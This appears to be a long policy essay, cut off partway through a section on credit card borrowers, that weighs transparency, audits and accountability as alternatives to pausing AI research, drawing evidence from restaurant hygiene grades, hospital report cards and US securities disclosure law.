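# Transparency and accountability as governance tools for deployed AI: the evidence from finance, medicines and software

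## What is the proposal, and what does it claim?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some governance tools apply early, by limiting which systems a company may train. Transparency and accountability usually apply later, around the time a system reaches its users. The company publishes facts about its product, outsiders check those facts, and a regulator or court can hold the company responsible if the product hurts someone. Governments applied such tools to banks, drug makers and food companies long before the AI industry existed.

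In April 2023, during a dispute over a proposed pause in AI development, Sasha Luccioni argued in Wired for an alternative. Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, wrote that transparency, accountability and guidelines for deployment could make AI safer without a halt to research. She added that similar initiatives had existed for decades in other sectors, a claim that can be checked against the long records of finance, medicines and software.

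### The call for a pause

Luccioni was answering *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March and became public about a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. The institute's page has since listed 31,810. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

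The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limit the requested pause to training runs larger than GPT-4 and exclude products already on the market. The letter itself states that it does not call for a pause on AI development in general, so "halting research" is a loose description of the request. Since nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a workable proxy.

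The letter justified the pause by arguing that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control the systems they were racing to build. The institute also suspected that companies would welcome a pause but were afraid to stop alone, so a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on each of them. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant-DNA experiments over safety worries agreed on rules for resuming them. It conceded that the governance measures it listed would take longer than six months.

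The pause letter's signatories did not all share the institute's outlook. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The sample is small and self-selected, but informative. Almost none of these signatories had much hope that a six-month pause would happen. Many cared more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about extinction, and some signed mainly to prompt regulators to act. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line. Andrew Barto, another signatory and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), wanted strong rules for industry but insisted that regulation "should not inhibit research", a position fairly close to Luccioni's.

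Another interviewee, the roboticist Benjamin Rosman, made the best argument for acting before release. Software developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it. Rosman feared that with AI, people might in some case "only have one shot at getting something right". If he is correct about even one kind of failure, fixing problems after release will not be enough to deal with it.

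### What the critics wanted instead

Luccioni told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the letter was "essentially misdirection". In her view, it drew attention to hypothetical powers of language models and offered a vague and ineffective remedy, while people were already suffering harms that legislators could address. In Wired, she proposed three measures instead. Companies should share information about their systems' data, code and safety features. Outsiders should audit those systems, with consequences for the company when an audit finds a fault. Society should agree on norms for where and how people use AI.

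The Distributed AI Research Institute published a statement on 31 March that made a similar argument. Fox Business, in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, identified its writers as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had written the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, which the pause letter cited in support. In DAIR (2023), they attributed the harm to what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems, and listed exploited workers, mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and concentrated power. They asked for regulation that "enforces transparency", so that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media and developers have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. They also wanted builders to be accountable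 for what their products put out. Mitchell, who by then worked at Hugging Face, as Luccioni did, also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's GPT-4 threshold was unclear.

Unlike these critics, who wanted more regulation, other opponents thought existing law was largely sufficient. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, of three Washington think tanks, warned that a pause would delay medical advances such as the early detection of strokes and cancers, and would give China an advantage. They wrote that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and industry-specific rules already governed algorithmic systems, and that lawmakers could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". They also wrongly described the letter as a call to freeze research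 and deployment. The argument still has supporters. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, again recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban.

The letter that called for a pause also proposed auditing, certification, liability for harm and new regulators. Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) recommended mandatory certification of high-risk systems by accredited third parties before deployment, strict liability for harm (liability without proof of negligence) for developers of general-purpose AI, and national agencies that require records of safety incidents. It also recommended that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment. In May the institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement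 on AI Risk* (2023) called for audits before any large training run begins.

So the main disagreement is over timing and whether a check at the point of use is enough. The laboratories did not take up the request in 2023. By the end of May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported no hint of even a slowdown. The question has stayed open. In July 2026, staff of several AI companies asked the US government to back tools for "pacing" development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Fortune, 2026).

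### The basic tools

A disclosure rule is a legal duty on a firm to publish specified information about its product or conduct, or to report it to a regulator. For example, a law might require a restaurant to print calorie counts on its menu. An audit is an examination of a firm's claims or conduct, against a stated standard, by someone outside the firm, such as a hygiene inspector who checks the restaurant's kitchen against a written code. It matters a good deal who chooses and pays the auditor. In finance the usual arrangement is a client-pays audit, in which the company under examination selects and pays its auditor, as if the restaurant hired its own inspector.

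Accountability means that a firm must answer for its conduct to a body that can impose consequences. A restaurant is accountable if the local authority can close it. A sector-specific rule applies to one industry because of that industry's dangers. For example, restaurants must legally keep raw chicken below a certain temperature.

The philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi define accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, in which the agent must justify its conduct and the forum supervises, asks questions and passes judgment. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, cites their definition and adds that those responsible must face consequences when their systems do not deserve trust. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* states that "Disclosure alone does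 not make an AI actor accountable." In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the agency, Goodman (2024) arranges the accountability tools in a sequence. Disclosure, documentation and access supply the material for evaluations and audits, which feed into liability, regulation and market pressure. Without the consequences that come from this last stage, a firm is free to carry on as before.

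This matters for reading the 2023 proposals because "transparency" can mean anything from a voluntary web page to a legal duty with penalties for false statements. Luccioni wanted something close to the legal duty, as did Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

### Where in a system's life the rules would apply

Training is the stage at which a developer produces a model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips. Deployment means making the system available for use, whether by the public or only by the company's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from release to customers and from development, when the tool is not yet operational.

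The internal version of a model may differ from the one customers use. It may comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse, and it may have permission to read the company's private code, write new code and launch training runs. The public gets metered and logged access through a fixed interface. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally first, and warn that companies may scale back public release for competitive reasons.

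The 2023 exchange largely passed over internal deployment, the stage between training and public release. The pause letter focused on training, while its critics focused on products that already affected the public. "Guidelines for deployment" could include or exclude internal use, which would change how much of a developer's activity they cover. Even the European Union's AI Act leaves open whether and how far it applies to internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

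### What "rather than halting research" has to assume

One can favour disclosure and audits without having a view on a pause, and the Future of Life Institute favoured them alongside a pause. The proposal's phrase "rather than" adds the stronger claim that rules on deployment are good enough to make limits on research unnecessary. That claim rests on four premises.

1. Harm arises mainly at deployment. If training a system, or using it inside the laboratory, can do serious damage, a check at public release comes too late.
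2. Someone can detect the harm in time. Users, auditors or regulators must notice the fault, and trace it to the product, before the damage grows beyond what they are able to handle.
3. People can repair the harm. The developer can fix or withdraw the product, and those it hurt can recover or receive compensation that means something.
4. Someone can compel correction. A body with legal power, adequate staff and access to the facts can make an unwilling company act.

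The critics of the letter rely on these premises to different degrees. The first is nearly explicit in the Stochastic Parrots statement. The Mozilla Foundation's *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, which summarizes an earlier Wired essay, also starts from the view that people get hurt by the practical failings of models in use. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole would let lawmakers wait for actual problems, so they depend heavily on detection and repair. Rosman's worry about having a single chance directly contradicts the third premise.

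The four premises seem more plausible for some harms than for others. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system discriminates against an ethnic group, an example the Future of Life Institute itself used. All four premises look reasonable here, because the damage begins when the bank starts to score applicants, lending statistics can expose it, the bank can reassess the applicants it refused, and a regulator can fine the bank. The premises look much less secure for a system that escapes its developer's control, so they need to be tested separately for each kind of harm.

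### Why finance, medicines and software, and what would count as success

Luccioni's appeal to other sectors was natural. When the NTIA asked the public which existing systems might serve as models for AI, the answers included the three used here. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* calls financial accounting an "obvious referent" and also discusses food and drug regulation and cybersecurity.

Each sector has relied on a different part of the chain. Finance has the longest experience of compulsory disclosure with outside auditors. Goodman recounts that the crash of 1929 led to the first reporting and audit requirements for US public companies, and that the collapse of Enron, an energy company with false accounts, led to stricter ones in 2002. Medicine regulation adds premarket approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Software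 is the product most like AI, and its makers have generally released products first and fixed flaws later, under much lighter rules.

The comparison has limits, some of which weaken the case for the proposal. Medicines law restricts research, since the US Food and Drug Administration can stop a drug trial from starting or continuing. Financial auditors can work from settled accounting standards, whereas Goodman in 2024 still described the evaluation of AI systems as an emerging field. The three sectors offer a good deal of evidence on whether outsiders detect harm, whether firms repair it and whether regulators can force them to, but they cannot show whether AI does its damage mainly at deployment.

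"Did it work?" also has at least three meanings. A rule may produce accurate information, change what firms do, or reduce harm. In the restaurant, the calorie count may be correct, the cook may change the recipe, and the customers may end up healthier. None of these guarantees the next. Customers may not read an accurate menu, and those who eat a lighter dish may then order dessert. Accuracy is much easier to measure than harm prevented, so a sector can accumulate plenty of evidence that its disclosures are true but very little that they make people safer.

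## How is disclosure supposed to change what firms do?

A law can require restaurants to print calorie counts without requiring them to change their recipes. If the food gets lighter, it is because owners expect customers to read the menu and order differently. Many disclosure rules depend on this indirect pressure, and legislators like them. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency policy at Harvard, counted 133 such measures adopted by the US federal government alone between 1996 and 2005, according to The American Prospect's review of their book.

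### From publication to a better product

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen US and international disclosure policies. They describe a chain reaction in which a firm publishes information, users notice it, understand it and change their choices, and the firm notices the change and improves its product. The policies often failed because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

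Disclosure can fail at publication, when a firm leaves out awkward facts or picks a flattering measure. Fung and colleagues warn that the rules have to keep ahead of firms looking for loopholes.

Whether users notice disclosed information depends a good deal on where and how it appears. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that posting restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 per cent at low-scoring restaurants, relative to the others. Yelp then put a prominent alert on the low scorers' pages, and purchase intentions there fell by a further 9 per cent, although the threshold for a low score had not changed. Restaurants that had received an alert also became less likely to earn a second one, so some owners apparently responded.

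People may also understand the information but not act on it, because they have no good alternative or care more about price. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) cites a study of US nursing homes in which public ratings led patients to choose better homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. It also cites a study in which school grades changed local house prices for a while, then lost much of their effect.

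At the end of the chain, the firm has to connect its lost business with the published fact, and improving has to be its cheapest response. Sometimes it is cheaper to improve the published figure without improving what it measures. If each of the four links in the chain held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only about one case in four.

### Would good firms disclose anyway?

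A well-known argument in economics, called unravelling, implies that many disclosure rules are unnecessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate versions of it in 1981. Good firms reveal their quality to stand out, buyers grow suspicious of the firms that stay silent, and the better of the silent firms then have to disclose too.

Suppose five firms have quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know the five scores but not which firm has which, and they pay according to the quality they expect. Each firm can publish its score, with proof, at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50, from each. The firms with 90 and 70 would earn more if buyers knew their scores, so they publish, and buyers lower their expectation for the other three to 30.

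| Scores of the silent firms | What buyers expect from a silent firm | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

The worst firm can stay silent, but buyers now know its score anyway, so a law forcing all five firms to disclose would change nothing.

The result needs several assumptions:

- Buyers can verify a published score. If firms can lie, all five will claim 90.
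- Publishing is free. If it cost the equivalent of 15 points, the firm with 30 would spend 15 to gain 10, so it would stay silent and buyers could not tell it from the worst.
- Each firm knows its own quality, and buyers know that it knows. Otherwise silence may only mean that nobody has run the test.
- Buyers care about the quality in question and agree on what counts as better.
- Buyers treat silence as bad news, and firms expect them to. If buyers simply took a silent firm for an average one, at 50, the firms with 30 and 10 would never publish.

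AI developers would have trouble with several of these, because they may not be able to prove that their models are safe, or even know whether they are.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people distrust silence. Volunteers played a simple game for cash, in which a sender held private information and chose whether to share it with a receiver. Senders shared good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their earlier guesses about the information. This is a serious problem for the unravelling argument, because most markets are far more complicated than the game, and someone who buys a house or chooses a surgeon gets very little such feedback.

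Unravelling was also incomplete among real restaurants. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D in 2011 and let restaurants decide whether to have them posted online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58 per cent of the later inspections led to a posted grade. Some of the cleanest restaurants withheld their grades, so a diner who assumed that every missing grade was bad would have misjudged them. They think the better A restaurants stayed silent to show that they had no need to boast, while weaker As and stronger Bs posted their grades to stand out.

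### The Los Angeles hygiene grades

For years, the best evidence that the whole chain could work came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens three evenings in a row. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant they inspected a letter grade for its window. The county had already been inspecting restaurants, but customers could now see the results.

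Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined the county's inspection records with confidential tax data on restaurants' revenue. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B, so customers were evidently acting on the grades.

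It was harder to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest mark that earned an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably raising the scores of restaurants that had just missed it. They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which did not depend on inspectors' leniency. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by about 20 per cent.

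The illness finding was influential. Fung and colleagues made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure. Ho and colleagues report that nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grading. They also found that, in 61 per cent of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the illness finding.

Ho and his co-workers at first accepted the finding. They planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome in a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but admissions varied so much that even a 20 per cent effect would be hard to detect. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that California law requires from doctors and laboratories.

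The longer data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch, and had largely spared the north. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, just after the peak, so their model counted a decline already under way as an effect of the grades. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, reported salmonella fell by about 41 per cent in 1998, compared with about 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, which none had. The estimated "effect" was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

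The model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie wanted to compare food-related admissions with other digestive admissions, and Los Angeles with places that had no new grades. This requires four separate trends, but their equation gave the comparison region a single trend for both kinds of illness. The effect can be seen using the rest of Southern California as the comparison. (The figures are on a logarithmic scale, on which one point is close to one per cent.) After 1998, food-related admissions fell by 19 points in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 points in Los Angeles and 9 in the rest of the region, so the grades seem to have had no effect. But the original equation assigned the comparison region a fall of 5 points for both kinds of illness, which matched neither. Los Angeles then appeared to have an extra fall of 15 points in food-related illness and an extra rise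 of 14 in other digestive illness, and both contributed to the estimated benefit of about 28 points.

Correcting the equation did not remove the effect in every comparison. A fall of 15 to 20 points remained in the comparison with the whole of California over the original five years. It shrank to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant when Ho and colleagues included campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

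Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene across southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that its illness rates had been falling since 1994. The supposed effect also appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had had time to grade most of the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. The egg outbreak seems a much better explanation for the decline.

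The grades may still have reduced illness. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, and Ho and colleagues concede that the improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even sizeable effects. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still stand. So there is decent evidence that diners responded to the grades, but no reliable evidence that fewer of them fell ill. Despite the correction, the Transparency Policy Project, the Harvard group behind *Full Disclosure*, still repeats the 20 per cent figure, giving falls of 13 to 20 per cent on its page about restaurant grades.

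### When disclosure makes things worse

In Los Angeles, critics can show at most a lack of benefit. Heart surgery is a more troubling case because the published numbers strongly affected behaviour. New York and Pennsylvania issued "report cards" on how patients fared after bypass surgery. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, supporters expected that patients would find the best surgeons and that hospitals would compete on quality, while sceptics feared that surgeons would protect their ranking by turning away the sickest patients.

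Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested both predictions on national data from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and found some support for each. The report cards matched patients with hospitals better. But according to a University of Bristol summary of the paper, hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments, which the report cards did not count. Spending rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced the welfare of patients and of society, at least in the short run. Hospitals might later learn to improve their surgery, but that would do little for patients refused an operation in the meantime.

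Disclosure can also do harm when an adviser reveals a conflict of interest, such as a commission on the product she recommends. The client is supposed to discount her advice accordingly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount such advice too little, and that disclosure can make the advice itself more biased. They give two reasons for the added bias: the adviser may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the client has been warned, and she may exaggerate strategically to cancel out the discount she expects. If she adds £10 to every valuation in anticipation and the client subtracts only £5, the client ends up worse informed than before. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

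Other laboratory results are more mixed. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers gave clients information about the value of jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar seem more valuable than it was. The advisers also had reputations to protect, as lawyers and doctors do. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can still worsen a conflict of interest, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the perverse effects of disclosure, but object that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious.

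I would not apply the coin-jar results to every disclosure rule. They concern a personal warning about an adviser's motives, from which the client learns that the advice may be wrong but not by how much. When a company publishes its test results, by contrast, readers have something to check.

### The case against mandated disclosure, and who else is reading

The most sweeping critics of mandated disclosure are the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that it fails so regularly that better drafting will not fix it. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right facts, firms have to present them properly, and ordinary people have to read, understand and use them, often for a decision they make once in a lifetime and would rather leave to someone else. Each disclosure may take only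 a few minutes to read, but nobody has time to read them all. Simpler forms help less than reformers hope, because the choice itself is still complicated. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules anyway, because they cost the government little and provoke less resistance than bans.

Ho and colleagues quote two critics who call disclosure a "spectacular failure". Even they had once accepted the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an example of simplification that worked, though by 2014 they doubted the "sensational" fall in illness. The re-examination of the hospital data therefore removed the most awkward exception to their argument.

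Their case is strongest where the consumer is the only reader. But people with more time and training also read much of what firms disclose. Analysts study company accounts on behalf of investors, and medical statisticians go through drug-trial data that few patients will ever open. Journalists and campaign groups can embarrass a firm whose customers never looked at the figures. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* (2012) argues for releasing detailed inspection records so that such intermediaries can assess how well a food-safety programme performs and explain it persuasively to the public. They might find problems like those in Ho's own research, which showed inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

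The Los Angeles dispute shows that disclosure can be useful even if mainly experts read it. Very few diners can have read California's reports on communicable diseases, but without them Ho and his co-workers would have had a much weaker case against a mistaken finding that was shaping policy around the world. Even so, it took about fifteen years for anyone to check the finding. Experts need the underlying data, because they could have learned almost nothing from the letter grade in a restaurant's window, and they need a reason to spend months analysing it.

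A regulator is an expert reader that may also have the power to act on what it reads. If it receives a developer's test results and can order a dangerous product off the market, customers don't have to notice, understand or choose anything. Luccioni's request for audits with consequences would work this way, while a label identifying synthetic media depends on the people who see it to respond.

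## Did mandatory disclosure protect investors and borrowers?

The accounting firm PwC advised the US government to treat company financial reporting as the "gold standard" when designing accountability rules for AI, according to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024). PwC earns much of its income from financial reporting, but the NTIA also considered the system relatively effective. Economists have argued since 1964 about whether the disclosure rules central to that system do investors much good.

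### What the Securities Acts required

Two laws set the reporting requirements that followed the 1929 crash. The Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company sells new shares or bonds to the public. The company must first file a registration statement that describes its business, management and finances, and must give buyers the main contents in a prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to securities that investors trade among themselves, which involve far more money and people than new issues (Wexler, 1975). It required companies on the national stock exchanges to file audited balance sheets and income statements regularly, even when they were not raising money. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has enforced both laws ever since.

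The SEC cannot approve or reject a security on its merits. A company may sell shares in a gold mine that has almost no chance of making a profit, as long as its prospectus makes that clear. Investor protection therefore depends on companies telling the truth and on someone using what they publish.

The two laws treat false statements differently. If a registration statement is false or misleading on an important point, buyers can sue the company without showing that it was dishonest or careless. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the issue) and accountants are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. But most lawsuits rely on an anti-fraud rule under the 1934 Act, and since 1976 the Supreme Court has required investors who sue under that rule to show intent to deceive. Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, report that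 87 per cent of the main private class actions for securities fraud in 2019 used this rule.

Many companies had published accounts voluntarily before 1934, but remarkably few disclosed basic facts such as their sales, production costs or auditor's name, according to Zhao, Li and Xu in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*. Individual states also had securities laws, but a company could escape a strict state by moving its legal seat to a lenient one. The Acts thus moved most large companies from partial to fuller disclosure, which makes their effect harder to measure than if companies had previously disclosed nothing.

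### Did new shares become better investments?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the first serious attempt to measure the benefit of mandatory disclosure. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared new industrial shares issued in 1923–28, before the SEC existed, with those issued in 1949–55. He followed each share for five years and divided the ratio of its later price to its issue price by the same ratio for the market average. A share that rose from $20 to $30 while the average share doubled scored 75, which meant its buyer would have done better with the average.

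| Years after issue | Average score, 1923–28 issues | Average score, 1949–55 issues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers of new shares lost nearly a fifth of their money in the first year, relative to the market. After that, the later issues performed better, and the difference was statistically significant in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed this mainly to the issues of 1928, which made up a third of the earlier sample and were soon followed by the Great Depression. He concluded that registration had not noticeably improved the quality of new securities, and he doubted that, after costs, the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar".

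Stigler compared two periods separated by a depression and a world war, and had no control group of companies exempt from the law. Dividing by the market average removes the effect of general booms and slumps but not differences in risk. Joel Seligman, a legal scholar who has defended mandatory disclosure since the 1980s, points out that Stigler did not match shares by their sensitivity to the market and ignored dividends. Stigler's tables also contained many errors. When the economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them, the later issues did better on average than the earlier ones in all five years, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

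The spread of results changed more than the average. One year after issue, the standard deviation of the scores was 43.7 in the 1920s and 23.9 in the later period, so fewer issues did very badly or very well. Stigler suspected that the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old had made 38 of the 53 issues he checked from 1923–27, but only 6 of the 26 from 1949–54. Friend and Herman thought instead that fuller information left investors with fewer surprises, and that investors who could see the risks avoided the riskiest issues. Stigler's figures are consistent with both explanations, because the spread would narrow whether the law stopped swindlers or promising young companies.

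### Did the 1934 Act make accounts more useful?

In 1973 George Benston, another economist, made a better comparison, between companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had published their sales before the 1934 Act and companies that had not. The Act required more new disclosure from the second group, so any benefit should have appeared there, but Benston found no gain in the value of its shares. An SEC commissioner replied to his work in a speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market: The Other Side* (Sommer, 1973).

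Benston's two groups of companies were too alike to make a good comparison. Zhao and colleagues quote an objection from 1975 that all 193 companies that withheld their sales had still published their net income and a balance sheet. The other group disclosed only slightly more. Benston also measured returns over long periods, when many other events could have moved share prices.

Binz and Graham kept Benston's grouping but looked only at the three days around each company's earnings announcement. The more investors trust a company's accounts, the more its share price should rise on good earnings and fall on bad ones. After the Act, investors reacted more strongly to a given amount of earnings news. The increase was larger for companies that had previously withheld their sales figures, and in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more intensively.

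Companies complied only gradually with the rule on sales figures, but the stronger reaction to earnings appeared immediately. Binz and Graham therefore suspect that other parts of the law, such as tougher enforcement, mattered more than the sales figures. They lacked data on costs, so they could not say whether the Act was worth having overall.

Zhao and colleagues used a broader measure of disclosure, the quality of a company's whole annual report, and compared the worst tenth of companies with the best tenth from 1932 to 1936. Company-specific share-price volatility fell in both groups, and the fall was about 10 per cent greater among the poor disclosers. The effect was smaller when they used total volatility. The poor disclosers' shares also became easier to trade, so the lower volatility was not simply the result of less trading. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as a sign of less manipulation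 by insiders, but they did not observe manipulation directly.

### What happened when smaller companies had to report?

For thirty years, the 1934 Act's reporting duties mostly did not apply to companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers rather than on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended the duties to the larger of these companies. Listed companies were a natural comparison group because they already had to report.

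*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that shares of the companies most affected by the amendments rose about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. From the first proposal until the law took effect, these shares gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent relative to those of listed companies of similar size and valuation. The estimate for this longer period is less secure, because anything else that favoured over-the-counter shares during those months would have contributed to it. Howell Jackson, a law professor at Harvard, cites a study by his colleague Allen Ferrell that found higher returns and a large fall in volatility. Jackson thinks Stigler was right to demand evidence but wrong about the value of extending the rules.

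Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011) question the earlier studies in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?* They found that most of the over-the-counter companies in those studies were already giving investors financial information. They also studied companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964, such a move brought new disclosure duties, whereas afterwards a company usually had them already. If investors valued the duties, the earlier moves should have raised share prices more, but there was no statistical difference. This result can't be explained by investors valuing the legal penalties more than the information, as Binz and Graham's results suggest, because companies that joined the exchange before 1964 took on those penalties as well.

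A later rule provided more evidence about the costs of disclosure. At the end of the 1990s, regulators required companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation service for small companies, to report to the SEC or leave. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) compared companies that had always reported, those that started to, and those that did not. The newly reporting companies' shares became easier to trade. Companies that had always reported also saw their share prices rise and their shares become easier to trade, even though their own duties had not changed. They may have benefited from being listed alongside more reputable companies. But the cost of reporting forced smaller companies off the Bulletin Board. Since companies could choose whether to comply, those that stayed were probably the ones with most to gain, so their results are weak evidence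 of how reporting would have affected the rest.

The SEC repeated the experiment in September 2021, when it barred dealers from publishing price quotes for most over-the-counter companies that did not disclose their finances. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities without current disclosures. Only about 800 companies began to disclose before the deadline, and their share prices rose 19.5 per cent relative to the market in the three days around their first sign of compliance.

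This figure cannot be read as the value of information, since shares rose even at companies that reported no revenue or growing losses, presumably because disclosure also kept them in the public market. Among companies that did not disclose, the proportion of securities with both a buying and a selling price on offer fell from roughly 90 per cent to under 15 per cent. Insiders chose not to disclose, but the rule that was supposed to protect outside shareholders left many of them holding shares they could hardly sell.

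Over-the-counter shares may not have been good investments in the first place. Chicago Booth's *On OTC Markets, Lowering the Bar for Regulation Lowers Market Quality* reports a median annualised return of about −37 per cent on these shares in 2001–10. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017) reports that they were harder to trade and more likely to crash where disclosure rules were weaker. These are associations, which may arise because the weakest companies gather where the rules are loosest.

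### Did a notice or a fee limit do more for credit card borrowers?

Borrowers have fewer options than investors, who can sell a share whose accounts look bad. The US CARD Act of 2009 is an unusually good test of how disclosure affects borrowers, because it combined a disclosure rule with direct limits on what banks could charge. It restricted late fees and over-limit fees, and it required monthly statements to show how much a cardholder would save by paying off the balance over 36 months instead of making only the minimum payment.

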